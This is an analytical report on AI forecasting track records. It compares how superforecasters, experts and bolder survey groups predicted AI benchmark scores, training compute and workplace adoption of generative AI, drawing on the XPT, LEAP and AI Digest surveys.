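# Do cautious forecasters misjudge AI capabilities but judge AI adoption and impact correctly?

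## What is the claim, and how can it be tested?

AI forecasts are numerical predictions about artificial intelligence with dates attached, such as the score a system will reach on a test by the end of next year, the share of workers who will use AI by a given year, or the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. Since 2022, several research groups have collected large numbers of these forecasts from AI specialists, the public and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, where most questions were about geopolitics and looked a year or less ahead. A forecast "resolves" when its date arrives and the organisers can compare it with what happened.

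Some resolved forecasts look bad for people who expected little change. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), while subject experts gave 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. People who defend the superforecasters often concede this miss but argue that their caution helped them forecast the slower changes in AI adoption and in its effects on jobs, productivity and growth.

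A cautious forecaster, in this report, is someone who predicts less change from the present than most people answering the same question. Whether this makes their forecasts more or less accurate depends on how much change actually occurs.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the defence has four steps:

1. On questions about what AI systems can do, cautious forecasters expected too little.
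2. On questions about how widely people use AI and what that use changes, they were about right, or expected more than happened.
3. The danger from AI depends mainly on use and its effects, and much less on test scores.
4. So the low estimates of AI risk that cautious forecasters gave can stand.

The estimates in step 4 differ a lot between groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 1%, while the median expert put it at 6%. The two groups were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI.

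Steps 1 and 2 are about track records, so they can be tested against resolved forecasts. Step 3 is a claim about how AI could do harm, and accurate forecasts about office software, however many, would not settle it. Step 4 also requires that people who judge adoption well judge catastrophe well. If step 2 turned out to be false, there would be one less reason to trust the low risk estimates, but that would not show that the risk is high.

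The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the best-known short version of steps 1 and 2 in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He wrote that AI models keep getting "more impressive" at the pace that people with short timelines predict, and "more useful" at the pace that people with long timelines predict. (A person's timeline is how soon they expect AI to match human abilities.) The line is often convenient for defenders of caution, but Patel's explanation of it fits their case awkwardly. He thinks that the models lack abilities that most jobs require, above all the ability to learn on the job, and that firms would adopt them very quickly if they had those abilities. Many people instead attribute the gap to slow diffusion, the time a technology takes to spread through firms, institutions and households after it exists, an explanation Patel calls "cope".

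If Patel is right, cautious forecasters were wrong about benchmarks but closer to right about ability in a broader sense, and adoption could rise sharply once AI gains the missing abilities. If slow diffusion is the cause instead, AI already has the ability and most firms have yet to use it.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, found the opposite pattern when she scored her own predictions for 2025. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI revenue, which she called "the reverse of the conventional wisdom".

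### What status-quo anchoring is

The usual explanation for forecasters' errors on AI benchmarks is status-quo anchoring, which means starting from the present state or past rate of change and adjusting too little. Four other forecasting methods are easy to confuse with it.

In an invented example, 5% of a country's law firms used AI to draft contracts in January of last year. This January the figure is 10%. Forecasters have to predict the figure for next January.

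A *no-change forecast* mechanically repeats the latest value, 10%. *Trend extrapolation* mechanically continues the recent rate of change, but the forecaster must still choose how to measure that rate. Another five-point gain gives 15%, while another doubling gives 20%. A forecaster who uses *base rates* looks at how quickly law firms took up earlier tools once a tenth of them had one. That could give 12% or 25%, since base rates don't inherently favour stability. A forecaster who is *pessimistic about AI*, and thinks that the contracts are bad and that firms will notice, might say 8%, a fall that anchoring alone would be unlikely to produce.

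The anchored forecaster knows about the doubling, and perhaps about the falling price, but still starts at 10% and raises his estimate only to 12%. This is an error because the evidence he had justified a larger change. Trend extrapolation can also become anchoring when a forecaster keeps the old rate despite good reasons to expect a new one.

A single answer of 12% could reflect anchoring, a base rate or mild pessimism. Answers on different subjects are better evidence, because a person who doubts AI in particular should be low only on AI, while an anchored person should expect too little change everywhere. The 2022 tournament offers a rough check, since it also had questions on climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress there. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while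 the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that draw carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were further from the outcome than the experts' on AI, but closer on climate technology. Even so, they predicted more change in climate technology than occurred, which would be surprising if they always anchored on the present. They were more cautious than the experts on both subjects, but they anchored on some questions at most.

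### Capability, adoption and impact

A *capability question* is about what an AI system can do in a test, such as the highest score any model will reach on a set of mathematics problems by a given date. An *adoption question* is about how many people or firms use AI, or for how much of their work. An *impact question* is about how that use changes productivity, employment or economic growth. The law-firm case is an adoption question. Whether those firms then hire fewer junior lawyers is an impact question, and the answer could be no even if every firm in the country buys the software.

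Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) use these three categories in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and add two more, scenarios and inputs. Scenarios are bundles of outcomes that describe a whole trajectory for the technology. Inputs are the things that drive AI progress, including investment. Investment is hard to place in the other categories because investors commit money to data centres before anyone has used the AI systems those centres will run, so the sums reflect expectations about capability and adoption together.

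Revenue is even harder to classify. It rises when more customers sign up, which is adoption, but also when existing customers use a better model for more of their work or when prices go up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts revenue among real-world impacts. Patel treats it as evidence about capability. He concludes that the models are nowhere near as capable as knowledge workers because AI companies earn a tiny fraction of the tens of trillions of dollars those workers are paid each year. Since a revenue forecast can be wrong for any of these reasons, revenue and investment need their own category. Otherwise, a defender of step 2 could count accurate revenue forecasts as successes on adoption and dismiss inaccurate ones as errors about capability.

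Companies may also report revenue as a *run rate*, which is recent revenue, usually a month's, scaled up to a year. A fast-growing company's run rate is well above the revenue it books that year, so a forecaster who confuses the two will seem to have forecast too low, even if they misjudged nothing about AI.

Some questions cannot be sorted into capabilities or adoption and impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth round of the same panel, which covered company valuations, hiring at technology firms and the building of very large data centres. A valuation, for example, is itself a kind of forecast, made by people with money at stake.

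### Three sets of forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants (89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams and the institute), who made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed groups, and they could revise their forecasts throughout. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions due to resolve in 2024 and 2030. One aim was to learn whether discussion would bring superforecasters and experts closer to agreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that after four months of discussion, neither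 group had materially changed the other's views.

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The resolved questions cover weapons, energy, carbon capture and AI progress. Two questions relevant to economic impact, on labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US output from software and information services, are not due to resolve until 2030. The XPT can therefore test step 1 of the argument, but so far it provides very little evidence on step 2.

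How cautious the superforecasters look also depends on which experts they are compared with. One reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Nobody has tested this, but if it is true, part of the gap between the groups' forecasts comes from who dropped out.

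The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), from the same institute, is a recurring survey that began in June 2025 and has many more questions about adoption and impact. Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts in its first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and a public sample of 1,400. For most numerical questions, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A panelist thinks the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below their 25th percentile, and is equally likely to fall above or below their 50th, or median.

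Panelists also see a historical baseline before they answer, which could anchor their forecasts. For the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, the baseline was 2%, but a later version of the paper it came from implied about 4.1%. Anyone who adjusted up a little from the baseline was therefore starting from about half the better estimate.

Murphy and colleagues report that superforecasters and experts in LEAP largely agree, though superforecasters expect slightly less progress. The "cautious" camp is therefore less distinct in LEAP than in the XPT. The earliest LEAP questions came due at the end of 2025. Many others run to 2030 or 2040, so early data can show only whether those forecasts are on track.

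*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a contrasting survey, whose respondents were not at all cautious. AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, gathered forecasts for 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most respondents came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, and every question was optional. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so only later respondents could take it into account. Epoch AI reports that half of the respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and that three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from these machines, such as human extinction, above 10%.

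If cautious forecasters judge adoption and impact correctly, bold forecasters should have overestimated both. The survey is only a weak test of this. Five of its eleven questions were about benchmarks, and four were about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The other two were about revenue and how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

### Four ways to measure a miss

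In the law firm example, 10% of firms use AI to draft contracts this January. Anna's median forecast for next January is 14%, and she gives a 10% chance that the share reaches 20% or more. Ben's median is 18%, and he is so sure of his forecast that he gives 20% or more only a 1% chance. The share then doubles to 20%, as it had doubled the year before.

| Measure | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to "20% or more" | 10% | 1% |
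| Where the outcome fell in the forecaster's own range | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
| Median forecast divided by outcome | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| How much sooner the share reached the median forecast | about 6 months | about 2 months |

Ben did worse on the top two rows and Anna on the bottom two. Both sets of figures are correct.

*Probability given to the outcome* suits yes-or-no questions, and most of the XPT's benchmark results come in this form. It is commonly scored with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and what happened, so zero is perfect. Anna gets 0.81 and Ben 0.98, while a forecast of 50% would get 0.25. The measure's weakness is that it depends on the threshold in the question. If the question had asked whether the share would reach 15%, Anna might have said 40%, and the same view would have looked like a mild misjudgement.

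*Position in the forecaster's own range* tests whether a forecaster's confidence is justified. Outcomes should land above a forecaster's 90th percentile one time in ten, so Anna's single miss is weak evidence of misjudgment. Repeated misses would be stronger evidence, though less so if the questions all depend on the same underlying progress, as AI benchmarks tend to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses this measure for contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which benchmark results fell in the "far right tail" of the forecasters' distributions. In the AI Digest survey, respondents could give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the true value. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it for the five benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for revenue. A forecaster can do well on this test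 by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

The *ratio of forecast to outcome* measures the size of a forecast's error without accounting for the forecaster's confidence. It is easy to understand, but it makes forecasts of slow-moving things look too accurate, because most of the outcome was already there when the forecast was made. Anna's ratio was 0.70, but a forecast of no change would have scored 0.50. Measured on the change alone, she expected four points and the actual rise was ten, a ratio of 0.40. The second figure is better for studying anchoring. The ratio of forecast to outcome also misleads near a ceiling. If 99% of firms end up using the software, a forecast of 90% has a ratio of 0.91, even though it puts the share of firms without the software at 10%, ten times the actual 1%.

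*Months early or late* turns the miss into time. A share that doubles in twelve months goes from 10% to 14% in just under six, so the figure Anna expected next January arrived around the end of June. When growth is steady and proportional, the conversion is

months = doubling time × log₂(outcome ÷ forecast).

For Anna that is 12 × log₂(20 ÷ 14), or about 6 months. If the share had taken four years to double, the same ratio of 0.70 would have meant a miss of about 25 months. An equally valid way to measure the error in the same forecast is to compare when Anna expected the share to reach 20% with when it did. If she expected growth of four points a year, she expected that to take two and a half years. It took one, so she was off by 18 months.

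This matters for steps 1 and 2 because capability questions are often about things that change quickly, and their forecasts are often probabilities, while adoption questions are often about things that change slowly, and their forecasts are often medians. For example, one forecast gave a 2% probability that AI would win a mathematics medal, and another gave a median for workplace use that was within a fifth of the true value. Comparing the two means comparing different measures as much as different kinds of question.

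None of the four can distinguish foresight from being right because little changed, either. If the share of law firms had stayed at 10%, Anna's forecast of 14% would have been less accurate than a no-change forecast, which takes no thought. Something similar happened in the XPT, where the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants beat neither a no-change forecast nor trend extrapolation, partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Cautious forecasters who were right about adoption have shown skill only to the extent that they did better than those two methods.

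## Did cautious forecasters expect too little of AI benchmarks and computing power?

The cautious forecasters of 2022 expected much too little progress on AI benchmarks. The experts also expected too little, but by a smaller margin. Newer forecasts from LEAP look too low as well, but in those the superforecasters are no longer clearly the more cautious group. There is much less evidence on computing power, and most of it concerns what companies spend on computing.

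### The 2022 tournament and the contests before it

The XPT forecasts can now be compared with four AI results. Three are benchmark scores, and the fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school pupils from around the world work on six new problems. AI systems achieved this in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group gave each result, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

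| Test | What it measures | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solving problems from school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Answering multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, such as law and medicine | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Answering multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | Solving new problems that require full written proofs | 2.3% | 8.6% |

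The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still put each below 50%. If each outcome is scored as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score is about 0.82 for the superforecasters and about 0.58 for the experts. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Four results are a small sample, and all four depend on the same family of language models, so one burst of progress could explain all four errors. But forecasters had made the same mistake a year earlier. In the first of Steinhardt's contests, in mid-2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and many considered a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model then scored about 50%.

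Steinhardt repeated the exercise. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind still expected too little progress, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. That paper also ranks the Hypermind group as the least accurate overall, and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus and Steinhardt himself as the best calibrated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that the experts did worse than the forecasters, so the ranking is in some doubt. Both sources report that both groups' forecasts were too low.

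### Newer forecasts from LEAP

LEAP's panelists made their forecasts after several years of such surprises, and their forecasts for a hard coding test were again too low. The test, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), is a regularly updated set of difficult programming-contest problems. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. The 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, and AI reached the median expert's figure for 2030 about five years early. A quarter of the superforecasters, however, expected 60% or more by 2030.

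The panel's forecast for FrontierMath has not resolved, but it already looks too low. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems, grouped into tiers by difficulty, with answers that a computer can check. For Tiers 1–3, the median expert expected a best score of 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%, according to Murphy and colleagues. About 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more.

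The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, which was compatible with reaching 75% by 2030. Progress has been much faster since then. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest problems. The LEAP question covers a different set of problems, so this score doesn't settle the forecast, but a model that can solve nearly all of the hardest problems has very probably passed 75% on the easier ones.

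LEAP also asked about *time horizons*, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates each model's success rate to how long the tasks take people. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which its curve predicts an 80% success rate. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours should succeed four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person three hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes. The 50% horizon is always longer because it allows more failures.

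When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. This was already above the public's prediction and close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

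To go from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months, the horizon would have to double about every seven months, which is also the doubling time METR published in early 2025 for the years since 2019. In 2025 the 50% horizon grew about twice as fast, doubling roughly every three and a half months, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. If the 80% horizon had kept growing at that rate from April, it would have reached about 8 hours by the end of 2026. The panelists may have expected a slowdown, but a median this close to the older trend is also what we would see if many of them had used an outdated rate.

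In the same survey, superforecasters gave a median of 2028 for when the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours, while experts gave 2030 and the public 2037. The superforecasters therefore expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of 2022. Even 2028 may be too late, because the Mythos result is less than one and a half doublings short of 8 hours. At the slower pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach 8 hours by early 2027.

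### How the bolder forecasters did

If caution caused these misses, people with bolder views should have done better. The AI Digest survey, with its much bolder respondents, gives some idea. They forecast the best scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts.
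- SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems taken from real projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
- Cybench has tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions.
- OSWorld has simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document.
- FrontierMath is the mathematics test described above.

The last column of the table compares the change each median forecast predicted with the actual change, so a value below 1 means the forecast was too low. The other figures come from Epoch AI.

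| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |

This is a much better record than the XPT's, though the comparison favours the AI Digest group because they were forecasting only one year ahead and had two more years of fast progress to learn from. They also had some luck on FrontierMath. The o3 model, announced partway through the survey, raised the best score to about 24%. The median answer was about 30% below the outcome before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, so the overall figure was near-perfect partly because these errors offset each other.

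On Cybench, even this group expected only a little over half of the gain. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave and found two that might explain this. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because they would attract scrutiny. On OSWorld, the lower forecasts tended to come from people who thought the tasks required a model to interpret what is on the screen, a known weakness of language models, but much of OSWorld turned out to be solvable without that. These are mistakes about particular tests, which a general habit of expecting little change would not produce.

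The group's forecast was too high only for SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents reasoned that AI companies train their models specifically to do well on it, and others that scores tend to climb quickly once past the halfway point.

Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers after 2030 forecast the five benchmarks slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, but Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone can expect high benchmark scores and still think that AI is decades from replacing workers, if they think the tests leave out most of what work requires.

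People who follow AI closely continued to underestimate it after 2025. In Redwood Research's post, a writer who works on AI safety said that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above his expectations. He then raised his expectations, and Opus 4.6 still exceeded them.

By 2025, superforecasters had high expectations for at least one benchmark. METR (2025) surveyed experts and superforecasters and found that many in both groups already expected AI to reach the top of RE-Bench by 2027, so learning that AI had beaten people on the benchmark's day-long tasks would hardly have changed their other forecasts.

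### Computing power

Training a large AI model requires an enormous amount of calculation, or *compute*, which researchers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Forecasters who expected little change would probably have greatly underestimated this growth.

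In the XPT forecasts that have had the most scrutiny, superforecasters predicted the cost of the largest training run, the price of computation and gains in the efficiency of training methods, but did not directly predict how much compute the run would use. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compared their answers with later estimates and with those of Ajeya Cotra, who published a well-known model of AI timelines in 2020.

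The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to use $35 million of compute, and gave only a 5% chance that it would use more than about $70 million. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run so far was already above $35 million. Hadshar reports that many forecasters had taken current costs and added "a modest multiplier", which is a clear example of anchoring on the status quo.

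These forecasters' underestimates are partly excusable. OpenAI had not disclosed what it was spending on GPT-4 when the tournament closed in October 2022, so the forecasters started from too low an estimate of current spending.

The superforecasters expected a dollar to buy 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already above their 90% range. Some forecasters had used old data and so unknowingly predicted that computing power would become more expensive. They had not looked up the current price, a mistake that would have distorted a bold forecast too.

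The superforecasters were more cautious than Cotra on some questions, but not on how fast AI's compute needs would fall. They expected the compute needed for a given standard in image recognition to halve every 1.6 years until 2030, while she had assumed a halving time of two to three and a half years for AI in general. The two forecasts may not conflict, because she expected narrow tasks to improve faster than AI as a whole. Epoch AI estimated from past data that the halving time was 0.75 years, shorter than in either forecast.

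Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these questions, and too few AI specialists answered to allow a separate comparison. Experts from all the tournament's fields combined tended to give answers closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters did, by about a factor of ten.

The superforecasters' longer-range answers imply very slow growth in compute. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 have spending on the largest training run doubling every 8.4 years and the price of compute halving every 4.1 years. Together these would raise the compute in the largest run by about 29% a year, compared with 300% to 400% a year in recent years. Fourfold growth every year until 2050 would multiply compute by more than a million billion, so growth has to slow at some point, and predicting a slowdown was not in itself a mistake. Only the 2024 forecasts have resolved, and they were wrong because the slowdown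 had not come yet.

Metaculus forecasters predicted training costs better than the XPT superforecasters did. The first question to resolve in a Metaculus series on the most expensive training run by each year resolved at $178 million. The crowd's median forecast was $127.7 million, and the outcome fell well within its middle range of about $60 million to $214 million. The XPT superforecasters' figure for 2024 was about a fifth of the outcome, though the two questions may count costs differently and the Metaculus crowd may have been able to revise its forecast for longer.

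Cotra originally forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, but lowered her forecast in 2022. In 2023 the most expensive known run still cost less than a tenth of her original forecast. But bold forecasters could also guess too low. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a later analysis which found that both Cotra and Tom Davidson, another researcher who models AI timelines, had underestimated the yearly growth of *effective compute*. Effective compute combines the amount of calculation with improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

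Forecasts of training FLOP are hard to score because companies have mostly stopped publishing the figures. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra 5.0 × 10²⁵, and labels both estimates "low-precision". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten notable models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. There are no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can yet say whether the 2026 projection was right.

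The trend in training compute has also become less regular. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released half a year earlier, because OpenAI put more effort into later stages of training on a smaller model. A forecaster who expected each flagship model to use more compute than the last would have been wrong about GPT-5, and a cautious forecaster would have looked right, even though GPT-5 was the more capable model. In METR's survey, experts and superforecasters both thought the growth of physical compute was unlikely to accelerate significantly. They thought a sudden speed-up was more likely in the improvements developers make to a model after its main training.

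The XPT superforecasters underestimated both how much companies would spend on the largest training run and how much computation a dollar would buy. These are the two compute questions that can be checked against later data. It remains unclear whether cautious forecasters in general expect too little training compute.

### Could faulty benchmarks explain the misses?

A defender of the cautious forecasters could argue that benchmark scores overstated what AI could really do, and that the forecasts were roughly right about it. Test problems leak onto the internet and then into training data, so a model can score well from memory. Some answer keys contain errors, and some tests have too few problems to give reliable scores. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* says that leaks often affect older benchmarks, and Epoch AI built FrontierMath partly to avoid leaks.

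The forecasters, however, were predicting scores, so a good forecast would have allowed for any effect of leaked problems on the MATH score. If leaks did raise the score, the forecast was still bad, but the forecasters may have understood AI's real abilities better than their predictions imply.

Leaked problems can't explain the olympiad result, because the organisers write new problems every year. This was the outcome that both XPT groups considered least likely. LiveCodeBench Pro also uses recent problems. If leaks were the main cause of the misses, we would expect forecasters to underestimate scores most on benchmarks with leaked problems. But there is good evidence of leaks on SWE-bench Verified, and it is the only benchmark whose score the AI Digest respondents overestimated. Leaks may well have raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, but nobody has measured by how much for the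 models used to resolve the XPT forecasts.

Faulty problems usually lower scores, because a model that gives a correct answer gets no credit for it. When Epoch AI reviewed the AI Digest survey, it doubted that errors had limited scores on SWE-bench Verified, because it estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI has since audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that hadn't seen the answers could realistically score at most around 84%. The respondents' forecast of 88% was too high for this flawed test, but they may not have overestimated the models' abilities.

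FrontierMath also had errors, and Epoch AI corrected 42% of its problems in June 2026. With the corrected answers, the 2025 score might have been higher than 40.7%, which would make the AI Digest median forecast of 40% look low.

Small test sets give the forecasters a better excuse. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the LiveCodeBench Pro score rested on only 15 problems. When the panelists made their forecasts, each of the top four models had solved just one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert forecast 14%, or about two problems, and so missed by about three. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would get five or more right about one time in twenty. The question counts the best score of any model, and companies test many models, so a lucky result is more likely than that.

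Chance could therefore explain much of the LiveCodeBench miss. Smaller uncertainties affect the AI Digest results. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems, and the organisers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so gaps of a few points on either test mean little. None of these uncertainties comes close to explaining why superforecasters gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance, or why the MATH score in 2022 was four times the forecast.

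Another complaint is that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. RE-Bench gives a model a clear goal and quick feedback, while a researcher at an AI company deals with millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. Epoch AI agrees and warns that a high score on RE-Bench does not mean that AI can automate AI research. The forecasts were still wrong, but this difference between benchmarks and real work limits how much anyone can infer from the errors about AI's usefulness to the people and firms that pay for it.

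## How well did they forecast the use of AI at work and in daily life?

The best test so far is the forecast of the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code). Superforecasters and experts gave LEAP almost the same answers. Their forecast for 2027 may turn out nearly right, but partly because two errors offset each other. They started from a figure that was too low and expected faster growth than has occurred. Superforecasters were much more cautious than experts about self-driving taxis, but the first of those forecasts can't be checked until January 2028.

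### The share of work hours

LEAP's organisers took the measure from a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 American adults, run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the results in its database, FRED.

FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* estimates that workers used generative AI for 4.1% of all work hours in November 2024. This is the midpoint between 1.6% and 6.6%, the lowest and highest shares that fit everyone's answers. Workers who used generative AI for their job in the past week reported on how many days they used it and for how long, choosing from ranges such as one to four hours a day. Someone who picked that range for every day of a five-day, 40-hour week used AI for between 5 and 20 hours, or 12.5% to 50% of their working time.

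The share was 5.7% in August 2025, according to a summary of the St. Louis Fed's results by AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training. It had risen to 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

LEAP's median expert forecast that AI would assist 4% of US work hours at the end of 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, and superforecasters gave similar answers, according to a summary in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* on the prediction site Manifold. The median member of the public expected 10% in 2030. The table compares the experts' forecasts with the survey figures, which are projections for 2027 and 2030. The low end assumes that the share keeps rising by 0.6 percentage points every nine months, as it has since August 2025. The high end assumes that it keeps growing by 54% every 18 months, as it did between November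 2024 and May 2026.

| End of | Median expert's forecast | Measured or projected share | Growth the expert expected from 2% | Measured or projected growth from 4.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 5.7% (August) | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 2027 | 8% | 7.5% to 9.7% | 4 times | 1.8 to 2.4 times |
| 2030 | 18% | 10% to 23% | 9 times | 2.4 to 5.6 times |

The 2025 forecast was too low. Panelists made it in the autumn of 2025, when the share was already well above 4%, but they had no way to know this because *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported the August results on 13 November, three days after LEAP's paper came out. The year-end share may have differed somewhat from August's, but it would have had to fall by 30% to match the forecast.

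The 2027 forecast of 8% is on track. The 2030 forecast is also on track, but the projections for that year vary so widely that almost any forecast would be. If growth stays as slow as it has been since August 2025, the public's 2030 forecast of 10% will be almost exactly right and the experts' 18% will be far too high. If the share keeps growing at a constant percentage rate instead, it will be more than double the public's forecast.

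There are some reasons to expect faster growth. In computer and mathematical jobs, AI assisted 15.1% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 11.8% a quarter earlier, though this figure is noisy because the survey reaches few people in any one field. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but no task has more than 70% adoption among the people who do it. They also found that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, so AI-assisted hours could keep rising even if few new people start using it. Still, the 2030 forecast would require the average American worker to use AI for a larger share of their work hours than people in computer jobs do now.

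### What the wrong starting value did

The outdated 2% baseline that panelists saw was for September 2024. In the same question, LEAP's organisers quoted a newer range of 1.3% to 5.4% (midpoint about 3.4%), so a careful panelist might have noticed the mismatch. The economists later revised the range again, which produced the 4.1% in the table.

LEAP will score the forecasts against the new figures, which puts anyone who relied on the 2% at a disadvantage. A panelist who correctly foresaw that use would roughly double between late 2024 and the end of 2027 would have started from 2% and answered 4%. That is about half the likely outcome, so she would have looked far too cautious. The median expert expected use to quadruple, about twice the growth that now seems likely, and so gave a forecast that may prove nearly right.

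Had the panel started from the better value of 4.1%, we estimate that it would have forecast 16.4% if panelists think in terms of growth, since they expected a fourfold increase, or 10.1% if they think in percentage points, since they expected a rise of six points. Both estimates are above the projected range for 2027. By this reasoning, both superforecasters and experts expected AI use to spread faster than it has, which is the opposite of status-quo anchoring.

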